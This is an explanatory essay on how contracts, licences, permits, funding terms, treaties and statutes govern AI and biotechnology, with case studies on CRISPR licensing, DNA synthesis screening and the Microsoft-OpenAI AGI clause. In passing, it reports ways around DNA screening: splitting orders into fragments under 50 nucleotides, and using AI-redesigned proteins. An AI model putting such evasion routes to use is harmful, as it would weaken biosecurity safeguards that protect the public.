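# Contracts, licences and other legal instruments for governing powerful technologies, and their limits

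## What contracts, licences, permits, pledges and treaties are, and whom each binds

A legal instrument is a document or official act that creates, changes or ends duties between people, companies or states. Governments, companies and research funders use several kinds to limit what others may do with a powerful technology. Some bind only the parties that signed them, while others bind everyone in a country. Voluntary pledges often serve the same purpose but are not legally binding.

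Suppose the developer of an AI model wants a customer, a biotechnology firm, never to use the model to design pathogens. The firm could agree to a contract promising this in return for access, and the developer could enforce the promise in court. The developer could instead use a licence, relying on its rights in the software to permit every use except that one. A government could require a permit to run such a capable model and make the ban a condition of the permit. A public funder could attach a funding condition, so that the firm gets its research grant only if it accepts the ban. The firm or the developer could make a voluntary pledge, which is a public promise that creates no contract and specifies no legal penalty. Several states could conclude a treaty, promising one another to prevent such work on their territory. A legislature could pass a statute that makes the work a crime, whether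 or not the people doing it had agreed to the ban.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the AI developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses, already bans designing biological weapons and modifying a biological agent to change its lethality or transmissibility. A US criminal statute and an international treaty, both described below, cover much of the same conduct.

### How a contract forms

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce between the parties who made it. One definition in the legal encyclopedia Am Jur 2d's *Contracts § 1* is a private, voluntary allocation of entitlements and obligations. Both features matter when contracts are used to govern a technology, because outsiders may never learn of a contract and nobody has to enter one.

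Lawyers look for a few elements in a contract, which the New York City Bar Association's *Contract Formation* illustrates with the sale of a used motorcycle. The buyer makes a clear offer ($1,500 in cash) and the seller clearly accepts it. Each side gives or promises something of value, called consideration, which here is the cash and the motorcycle. The purpose must also be lawful. Courts judge intention by an objective standard, so private reservations count for little. Raritan Valley Community College's textbook chapter *The Agreement* quotes the usual American definition of an offer, a show of willingness to deal that justifies the other side in thinking its assent will close the bargain. A manager who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms has therefore usually agreed to them.

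AI companies form contracts with little formality. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the agreement takes effect when a business customer consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. The customer pays fees and the supplier gives access, so there is consideration on both sides. The ban on pathogen design is in a separate usage policy, which the main terms incorporate into the contract by reference. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require less of individuals, who agree by opening the service.

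The same elements explain why a pledge is normally not a contract. If a developer announces on its website that it will never serve pathogen designers, it has not made a bargain with any particular reader, and no reader has given it anything in return.

### Privity, standing and remedy

Privity is the rule that a contract generally gives duties and rights only to its parties. The limit on duties and the limit on rights both cause problems.

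The biotechnology firm builds an app on the developer's model, and a laboratory in another city uses the app. The laboratory has signed nothing with the developer. Anthropic's usage policy covers the end users of products built on its models, but the commercial terms apply to them mainly through the customer that built the product. The customer promises that its users will comply, and Anthropic may suspend the customer's access if one of them does not. The customer must also defend and indemnify Anthropic if a third party sues over a use that broke the policy. The supplier therefore has leverage over the laboratory without a contract with it, as long as the model runs on servers that the supplier can switch off.

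The other half concerns rights. If the firm breaks the ban and people fall ill, they cannot sue for breach because they are strangers to the contract, although they may have other claims, such as negligence. The developer can sue, but it may have lost very little money. A contract-law textbook summary from Oxford University Press calls it a legal "black hole" when the only party with a claim has no substantial remedy because the loss fell on someone else.

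Legislatures and courts have made exceptions to the rule. Under the UK Parliament's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, an outsider may enforce a term if the contract expressly says so, or if the term purports to benefit the outsider and nothing in the contract shows that the parties meant otherwise. The Lord Chancellor's Department explained in its notes to the Act that the contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, though the outsider need not exist yet. The outsider can seek the same remedies as a party could. Once the outsider has the right, the parties generally cannot agree to change the term in a way that affects that right without the outsider's consent, unless they reserved the power to do so. A developer and a customer could use the Act to let a public safety institute enforce a ban on pathogen design, but they could not use it to impose a duty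 on another company that never agreed.

American law reaches a similar result using a different test. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 301. Third-Party Beneficiary*, quotes the distinction between intended beneficiaries, whom the parties meant to benefit and whose right to performance fits the parties' intention, and incidental beneficiaries, who merely happen to gain. A member of the public would probably count as incidental under an ordinary software contract. Anthropic's commercial terms, which California law governs for most customers outside Europe, state that they operate for the benefit of the parties and their permitted successors, which makes an outsider's case even harder.

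Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. (American lawyers often use the word only for the injury that a plaintiff must show, and call the rest a "right of action".) The US Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011) shows that an outsider may be unable to enforce a contract even when the contract names it. Drug manufacturers had signed a standard agreement with the US health department that capped their prices for hospitals and clinics, most of them serving the poor. A county that ran such clinics alleged overcharging and sued on the agreement. The Court rejected the suit because Congress had given the clinics no right to sue under the statute behind the scheme, and the agreement only repeated the statute's terms, so a suit on one was in substance a suit on the other. The Court left open whether an agency may authorise outsiders to sue on a government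 contract, but it would not infer such permission from a form that merely restated the law. Anyone who wants a hospital, a research institute or a member of the public to be able to enforce a promise should therefore say so in the contract, after checking that no statute prevents it.

A remedy is what a court can order after a breach, usually damages (money to make good a loss) or an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something). Contracts often limit remedies in advance. Anthropic's commercial terms send most disputes to private arbitration, exclude indirect losses, and cap each side's liability for damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that paid $20,000 in that period would owe at most $20,000 on a direct claim for breaking the pathogen ban. The cap does not apply to the firm's duty to indemnify Anthropic, so claims by outsiders against Anthropic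 could cost the firm far more. Either side may still ask for an injunction.

In day-to-day use, the supplier relies less on courts than on its control over access. Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. It can do this without a judge, but only if it notices the violation.

### Licences, permits and funding conditions

English uses "licence" for two different things, and Anthropic's commercial terms contain both. One is a rights holder's permission to use something, usually on conditions, as when Anthropic permits a customer to use its services. The other is a permit, which is a government's permission to do what would otherwise be unlawful. Export licences and reactor licences are both permits, and Anthropic forbids the customer to export its services to places where the law requires an export licence that the customer does not have.

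Licences and permits each lift a prohibition that already exists. A copyright holder can generally stop others from copying its software, and a licence allows some of that copying. Someone who copies outside the licence's conditions may therefore be infringing copyright even if no contract was formed. With a permit, the prohibition comes from a statute, and an agency decides whom to exempt, within the powers the legislature gave it. The permit holder cannot agree with its supplier to drop a condition. A copyright holder, by contrast, can waive its own conditions whenever it suits it. In the opening example, a developer short of revenue could drop the pathogen ban for one large customer, and nobody else would have grounds to object unless some other law or contract prevented it.

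Governments often set funding conditions, as they do permits, but funding conditions lift no prohibition, so a body that refuses the money stays free to act. In *Astra*, drug manufacturers had to sign a price agreement to remain eligible for Medicaid, the large public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A manufacturer that valued its pricing freedom more could in principle have stayed out. The strength of a funding condition therefore depends on how much the recipient needs the money. A university laboratory that lives on grants will accept demanding conditions, while a company with private investors may not apply.

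### Treaties and statutes

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that consent to it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. According to *About the Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, it has 187 states parties, and four more states have signed but not completed the steps to become parties. Each state joins through its own constitutional process.

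The biotechnology firm is not a state and has not consented to the convention. Some countries' courts apply certain treaty terms directly, but a ban that carries prison sentences usually needs a domestic law. Article IV of the convention therefore requires each party to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the banned activities within its territory and anywhere under its control. The US Congress added a chapter on biological weapons to the federal criminal code, in an act whose statement of purpose refers to the convention, which the Senate had ratified in 1974. The treaty's ban became a separate federal crime for individuals and companies only when Congress added that chapter.

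The resulting statute, the US Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), applies to "whoever" knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. It also covers offences abroad committed by or against Americans. The same chapter provides for injunctions and for seizing and destroying materials.

The statute covers far more people than Anthropic's usage policy and has a far wider range of penalties, but its main offence covers less conduct. That offence requires an agent to be "for use as a weapon", and Congress declared that the original act was not meant to restrict peaceful research. A vaccine laboratory that makes a virus more transmissible to study it may commit no crime under this provision, but it would break the usage policy if it used Anthropic's model for the work without an exception.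 A private supplier can set cautious limits without having to prove anyone's intent. It also sees how customers use its service, which prosecutors ordinarily do not.

There are good reasons not to leave the whole matter to suppliers. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) argued that agreements between a government and a single company lack the public deliberation, democratic accountability and durability that statutes provide. Her argument concerned military AI, but it also applies to pathogens, because two companies can settle a question of public safety without telling anyone and reopen it the next year.

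### The instruments compared

The entries below give the usual position, but the wording of an instrument or the law of a country can change it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Can outsiders read it? | How it changes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Its parties | The parties; outsiders only if the contract or the law gives them the right | Often not, though standard online terms are public | Both sides agree, or one side acts under a power in the contract | Completion, expiry, notice, or termination for breach |
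| Licence | Those who use the work under it | The rights holder | Yes for a public licence, often not for a negotiated one | The holder issues new terms, which may not reach existing users | Expiry, or withdrawal where the terms allow it |
| Permit | The permit holder | The agency that issued it, and sometimes prosecutors | Partly; agencies often keep commercial details confidential | The agency amends it within its legal powers | Expiry, surrender or revocation |
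| Funding condition | The recipient who takes the money | The funder, mainly by withholding or reclaiming money | Often, if the funder is public | The funder writes new terms into the next award, or both sides agree | The funding period ends, though some duties may outlast it |
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody, as a matter of contract | No court directly; staff, customers and the press can apply pressure | Yes | The promisor rewrites it | The promisor withdraws or ignores it |
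| Treaty | States that consented | Other states parties, through whatever procedures they agreed | Nearly always | The states parties accept an amendment | Withdrawal, expiry or joint termination |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope | Prosecutors and agencies; private persons only where the law lets them | Yes | The legislature amends it | Repeal, an expiry date, or a court ruling against it |

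### Three limits

Weak enforcement is the first limit. A promise not to design pathogens does little good if the other side cannot detect a breach, or if the only remedy comes after the harm. Tillipman found this problem in military contracts, where a supplier that objects to a use may wait months or years for a ruling. In her account, enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls the supplier keeps after the customer has its model. Treaties and pledges are even harder to enforce, because no ordinary court enforces either.

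Drafting is also slow relative to the technology. Nay (2023) noted in *Law Informs Code* that the parties to a contract cannot foresee every contingency, and that legislators cannot predict all the circumstances in which their laws will apply. The Biological Weapons Convention took almost three years to go from signature to entry into force, and its drafters were not thinking about software that designs organisms. Online terms can change much faster. Anthropic can revise its commercial terms on 30 days' notice without the customer's signature, so it can loosen a ban as quickly as it can tighten one.

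The last limit is that contracts and treaties depend on consent. The biotechnology firm can end its contract with the developer at any time by giving notice, then look for a supplier with looser terms or a model it can run on its own machines. A statute can stop the firm from avoiding the terms this way within one country, but doing so across countries takes a treaty, which binds only the states that agree to join.

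## Deciding whether a contract is the right instrument

A contract can restrain a dangerous use of a technology only under fairly specific conditions. Four questions help a drafter check for them before writing any terms:

1. Does one party control something the other needs?
2. Does anyone in the negotiation represent the people who would suffer the harm?
3. Would anyone notice a breach?
4. Would money or withdrawal repair the damage?

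If all four answers are yes, a contract is probably enough. Each "no" is either a gap the drafter must fill or a reason to choose another instrument. The same questions apply to licences and funding conditions, which also work only if one side wants what the other has.

### Why each question matters

People accept restrictions to get something they want, such as access to a model, permission to use a patent, or a grant. If they can get an equivalent elsewhere, they will accept the restriction only while it burdens them less than switching would.

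Representation matters because two parties can gain by shifting risk to a third. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a deal an externality. Suppose an AI developer normally blocks requests to redesign viruses, and a biotechnology firm offers it an extra $1 million to lift the block. The firm expects to earn $3 million from the faster work, so it gains $2 million and the developer gains $1 million. If lifting the block adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an outbreak that costs other people $100 billion, those people bear an expected cost of $10 million, and society is $7 million worse off. The outsiders cannot pay the developer to refuse, because there are millions of them and they don't know about the negotiation. They could sue for negligence after an outbreak, but the firm could pay only a tiny part of the $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it weigh the full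 cost.

An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's liability, does not solve this problem. Sigma-Aldrich's *CRISPR/Cas9 Limited Use Label License*, which comes with some of the laboratory supplier's gene-editing products, requires the buyer to cover the patent holders' liability for any release or "outcross" of material into soil or water. The clause determines which party pays and may make the buyer more careful, but it gives a neighbouring farmer no claim. In *Contract clauses*, its guidance for public buyers of AI, the Open Contracting Partnership advises against long contracts devoted to transferring risk to the other side.

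A government contract may not represent the people it affects either. In 2013, Michigan bought a system that included software to detect benefit fraud, and over the next two years the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that neither the original contract nor the one for the system's replacement had meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits. The claimants, who had the most to lose from the missing terms, were not parties to either contract.

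The third question, whether anyone would notice a breach, depends largely on where the restricted activity happens. A company that runs software on its own servers can see how customers use it, but a chemical supplier usually can't see what buyers do with its product after delivery.

The fourth question is whether the possible loss is commercial or irreversible. Damages can pay for a replacement when a supplier delivers late, and withdrawing access works when the harm depends on continued access. Neither helps much once an organism that reproduces has been released, so someone has to check for that kind of harm before the act.

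### Funding terms: the NIH Guidelines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, sets safety rules for genetic engineering through its grants. The NIH Guidelines cover research with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA molecules together, and an amendment extended them to synthetic DNA (NIH, 2012). They assign duties to researchers, safety officers and institutions, and institutions have biosafety committees that they can register with NIH. Despite their name, the guidelines are compulsory for those they cover. *NIH Guidelines overview*, a slide presentation, describes them as a term and condition of NIH funding.

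Under the funding term, an institution that receives any NIH money for this kind of research must apply the guidelines to all such research it performs or sponsors, including privately funded projects. The presentation explains that biosafety means little unless every investigator at an institution observes it. North Dakota State University's *Maintaining compliance with NIH Guidelines* warns researchers that the university could lose its NIH funding for all research of this kind because of a breach in any one study. The university therefore has a strong reason to police its own laboratories, which makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach.

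NIH also gives outsiders some say in its rules. In August 2023 it asked for public comments on proposed rules for containing gene-drive organisms, and it adopted the rules in April 2024, according to Virginia Tech's *Revisions to the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Research* (2024). A gene drive is a genetic element that offspring inherit more often than usual, so it can spread through a wild population even if it does not help the organism reproduce.

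The guidelines, like any funding condition, do not cover purely private work. A company that takes no NIH money for such research can run the same experiment without a biosafety committee, unless another law or funder requires one.

### Patent licences for CRISPR and gene drives

Patent holders can restrict some companies that funders cannot. CRISPR is a tool for cutting and changing DNA at chosen places, and the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, controls several of the main patents on it. While a patent lasts, nobody may lawfully use the invention without the holder's permission. The Broad Institute has used this power to forbid applications it considers harmful.

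When it licensed the patents to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it included terms for the benefit of "a party not at the negotiating table: the public", in the words of Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017), in *The rise of the ethical license*. The institute's chief business officer, Issi Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, set out three bans for agricultural licences, and the institute applies a fourth to human medicine:

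- **Gene drives.** Licensees may not use the technology for them at all, because a gene drive could disrupt ecosystems.
- **Sterile seeds.** Licensees may not create seeds that grow into infertile plants, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. They may still edit plants that are naturally sterile.
- **Tobacco.** Licensees may modify tobacco only as a model organism in research not aimed at selling tobacco, or to manufacture other products such as therapeutic proteins.
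- **Human germline editing.** The institute does not license changes to eggs, sperm or embryos, which later generations would inherit. Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* applies this rule to all its gene-editing technologies.

When a laboratory opens or uses a CRISPR product bought from Sigma-Aldrich under the Broad patents, it accepts the licence's bans on gene drives, germline editing and tobacco. A buyer that breaks the terms loses its rights immediately. It must then destroy the product, any cell or animal made with it, and their progeny, and notify the seller in writing. But the licence includes no right to inspect the buyer's laboratory, so the seller would probably learn of a breach only from a publication or an informant.

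The institute's control also has gaps. It requires no written licence for academic and non-profit research, so a university laboratory that makes its own CRISPR tools may never agree to the restrictions. Other groups also own rival patents, and *Patent protection for CRISPR*, a review of the field, identified three groups of scientists with foundational ones. The institute got the seed company DuPont Pioneer to offer a joint licence with the same agricultural bans, as Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* describes, but other patent holders are not obliged to do the same. Guerrini and colleagues pointed out that restrictions lower the value of a licence, and that some owners might license lucrative uses that most people oppose, such as germline editing.

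In 2016, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who co-wrote a gene-drive patent application filed by Harvard, proposed using patents to regulate academics. According to MIT Technology Review's *Stop gene spills before they happen*, researchers would be allowed to use the patented methods only if they were open about their work and followed agreed procedures to prevent escapes. Esvelt compared the idea to "copyleft", in which programmers use their copyright to keep software open. The magazine quoted the view that patent law permits such conditions, but that Esvelt might have to sue people to make them take a licence and comply.

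Esvelt also wanted to keep companies out. He argued in *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology* that, for the foreseeable future, only non-profit organisations should develop tools meant to alter the shared environment. Esvelt (2020) told the European Parliament that intellectual property already prevented for-profit use of gene drives, and asked for a public registry in which researchers would need a community's sponsorship to proceed. The registry would deal with the second question, which patents alone leave open because a patent holder can exclude companies without asking the people who live where the organism would spread.

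### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. To screen an order, a supplier compares the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations began working on safeguards after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and from the mid-2000s suppliers could choose to use screening software.

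The US government then turned to funding terms. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal life-sciences money to buy only from suppliers that screened. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department page, explains the requirement. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and will not be in full force until October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, analysed the replacement in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

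Under the new policy, recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening tools and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

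These terms do well on the third question, because suppliers see each order before they ship it. They do less well on the first, because the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut suppliers that screen. NTI also noted that a future administration can revise the policy and that NIST's duties depend on available funds.

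Scientists have found further gaps in the rules, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026), which summarises a report in *Science*. Esvelt warned that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, so the many already in laboratories remain open to misuse.

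Closing the main gap would take a statute. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 10197, and in November NTI was urging Congress to merge the two. Some of the companies that would have to comply want the law. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

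### Testing the case for contracts

**Speed.** Guerrini and colleagues argued that a patent owner can act alone, whereas public policy needs agreement among many groups. The biotechnology record supports this. The Broad Institute settled its bans on certain agricultural uses after consulting outside experts, while the federal government took 18 months to replace an existing screening framework. But part of the time saved comes from not consulting the public, and contracts can be slow to change. Kim and Kesari found that US state AI contracts in one dataset lasted seven years on average, and that renegotiating core terms midway was costly.

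The ban in the tobacco clause is well tailored to its purpose, since it blocks cigarettes but permits medical proteins. Most contracts get less attention. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% were boilerplate and only about 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. Boilerplate is often harmless, but tailoring a contract requires a party with the expertise and incentive to do it.

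**A contract can bind foreign laboratories that a US statute normally would not.** Sigma-Aldrich's licence, for example, requires buyers in countries without laws on genetically modified crops to follow US federal rules for them. But the patents behind the licence are national, so the holder has less power in countries where it has no patent. Making rules a condition of market access may spread them abroad more effectively. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggested that US purchasing requirements could lead foreign DNA suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty, because they want American customers.

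**Private knowledge.** A technology's developer is often the first to see how people might misuse it, and can sometimes fix a weakness quickly. In October 2025 researchers reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade DNA screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. This is probably the strongest of the four claims. It supports giving companies a part in the checking, but it doesn't show that they alone should decide how much risk the public bears.

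### The pathogen-design example

In the earlier example, an AI developer wants to stop a biotechnology firm from using its model to design pathogens. The developer controls access to a model on its own servers, so the answer to the first question is yes, unless the firm can easily switch to another model.

On the second question the answer is clearly no. An outbreak could harm people anywhere, and neither company represents them.

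The developer can monitor requests, so it has a reasonable chance of noticing a breach. But it may struggle to tell vaccine research from harmful work, and it cannot see what happens in the firm's laboratory. A DNA supplier that screens orders might catch a harmful project that the developer misses.

Suspending the firm's account or claiming damages would not undo the harm. The firm would still have any design it had already saved, and damages capped at a year's fees would be tiny compared with the harm from an epidemic.

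A funding condition would fill only part of the gap, since the firm may take no federal money and even grant recipients have some leeway. A US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which includes work that makes a pathogen more transmissible. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that funded institutions must also monitor some research that the government does not pay for. But designing a pathogen with an AI model is purely computational work until someone builds the pathogen, and the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as mostly permitting such work.

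The right instrument is therefore a statute requiring every developer of a sufficiently capable model, and every DNA supplier, to check customers and block dangerous requests, whoever funds the work. S. 3741 would create this duty for DNA suppliers, and model developers would need a similar one. The existing law against making biological weapons would still apply to anyone who got past these checks.

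The contract is still useful alongside the statute, because the developer can use it to set stricter limits and to cut off a customer the same day. Until a legislature acts, the contract may be the only restraint on the firm. In that case the developer should at least name a public safety body that can enforce the ban, where the governing law allows this, and promise not to waive the ban without that body's consent.

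## Defining the event that triggers an obligation

Some duties in a technology agreement should start or stop only when a particular event occurs, and a term that sets this condition is called a trigger clause. An AI developer might promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, or to cut off a biotechnology firm's access once a model becomes good enough to design pathogens. The parties have to agree on whether the event has happened before they can agree on whether the duty exists.

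### Rules and standards

A drafter can describe the triggering event with a precise rule, such as a speed limit, which fixes the test in advance. The alternative is an open standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, which names a general quality and leaves someone to judge later whether it was met.

Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they cover some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. People can also avoid a rule by staying just outside it. An attacker could get round the 50-nucleotide threshold for DNA screening, for example, by ordering shorter fragments. Under a standard such as "orders that could contribute to a dangerous sequence", a supplier could consider the fragments together. But two suppliers might judge the same order differently, and an honest customer could not tell in advance which orders would go through.

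The case for a standard is stronger when the drafter knows little about the technology's future. But when a lot of money depends on whether the event has occurred, each side will argue for whichever reading of a standard favours it, which strengthens the case for a rule. AI contracts often involve both conditions, so either choice has drawbacks.

A trigger clause needs three parts. The indicator is the fact that counts as the event, such as a test score or a level of profit. The decision-maker is the person or body that decides whether the event has occurred. If the clause does not name one, a court or arbitrator will decide, perhaps long after the duty should have begun. The backstop date is the day the duty starts or ends even if nobody has decided whether the event has occurred.

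### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known trigger clause in AI depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. In 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its technology. OpenAI's announcement that year referred to licensing only "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

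The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. This definition is open to interpretation, since a reader could measure "most" work by jobs, hours or wages, and could include or leave out physical labour.

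OpenAI's board decided whether the company had achieved AGI. If the board found that it had, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The purpose was to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, reported that Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing later ones. OpenAI therefore had sole power to make a declaration that would have freed it from obligations to its largest outside investor.

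When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies reportedly added a second definition, "Sufficient AGI". The Decoder relays the details from the news site The Information. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled. The AI did not have to earn the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method for making the determination.

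This revision reduced OpenAI's control over the decision and replaced a phrase about human work with a sum of money. The sum made the test look more like a rule than it was, because whether a system *could* earn a given amount is a forecast that depends on prices, competitors and costs as well as on the technology. Microsoft's power over the method may have let it delay a finding that would cost it money.

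Commentators often give the threshold as $100 billion, a figure from a December 2024 report in The Information, which cited documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. In the passage Willison reproduces, the figure is the approximate total owed to OpenAI's "earliest investors, including Microsoft". The Decoder described the test slightly differently, as human-level performance at most commercially valuable work plus returns of around $100 billion or more.

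Evidence at the Musk trial confirmed part of this. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 contained a $92 billion target, and GeekWire traces the target to a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president to its board. But an expert witness for Musk testified that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their targets (Luciano-Adams, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, 2026). The $100 billion is therefore best treated as a reported figure for one group of investors.

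Luciano-Adams reports that Microsoft's $92 billion target was also to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI paid it. Four such increases would take it to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI test followed the investors' targets, it became harder to meet each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

Accounts also differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI, and Musk's lawyer said in court that the 2023 terms extended Microsoft's access to AGI. If so, a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity but not its access.

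**The expert panel of October 2025.** By 2025 the chief executives openly disagreed about AGI. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested it was within sight, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such claims as hype and proposed 10% annual growth in world output as the real test. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional company, and Microsoft withheld it while seeking to remove the AGI clause. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a higher threshold.

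Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI in September, and the binding agreement followed on 28 October. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

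With the panel, OpenAI would no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, and the dates limited what either company could lose through a wrong or late decision. Microsoft would keep its main licence even if AGI arrived early, and OpenAI would recover its research methods even if AGI never arrived. But the announcement did not explain who would choose the panel or how long it would have to decide, and the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft also had no fixed end date, since they were to continue until the panel verified AGI.

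On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies sought to reassure the market with a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The statement clarified that a deal with Amazon had not altered the trigger, but it did not fix any of the gaps.

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. Under the April terms published by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the rate as 20%. OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied.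 The amendment gave the open-ended revenue share an end date and a maximum, so neither company needed a panel to determine when the payments would stop.

By removing the trigger, two well-advised companies showed that they preferred fixed dates to any test of AGI they could devise, even after seven years and several attempts at a definition. Their choice does not show that every capability trigger will fail, because this one had a vague indicator, billions of dollars depended on it, and for most of the time it was in force, one of the interested parties decided whether it had been met.

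People outside the deal were also worse off. The clause had a public purpose, but the public could not enforce it, and the companies were free to renegotiate it whenever both saw an advantage. They had largely given up the power to withhold AGI from Microsoft in October 2025, when they extended its licence to later models. The non-exclusive licence still serves part of the original purpose, because OpenAI can now sell its products through Microsoft's competitors.

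### A benchmark score

A benchmark, a standard set of test problems, seems a better indicator than a phrase about human work. For example, the companies could have agreed that OpenAI would be deemed to have achieved AGI when a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to discover for itself.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could have passed or failed the same score threshold depending on the test harness, the software that presents the test to the model and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

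| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All six runs with the Provider Adapter would satisfy the 90% clause, and none of the runs with the Standard harness would. A spending limit would not be neutral between the harnesses. For example, a limit of $20,000 per run would exclude every Standard run and admit four of the six Provider Adapter runs.

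The difference comes mainly from memory. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

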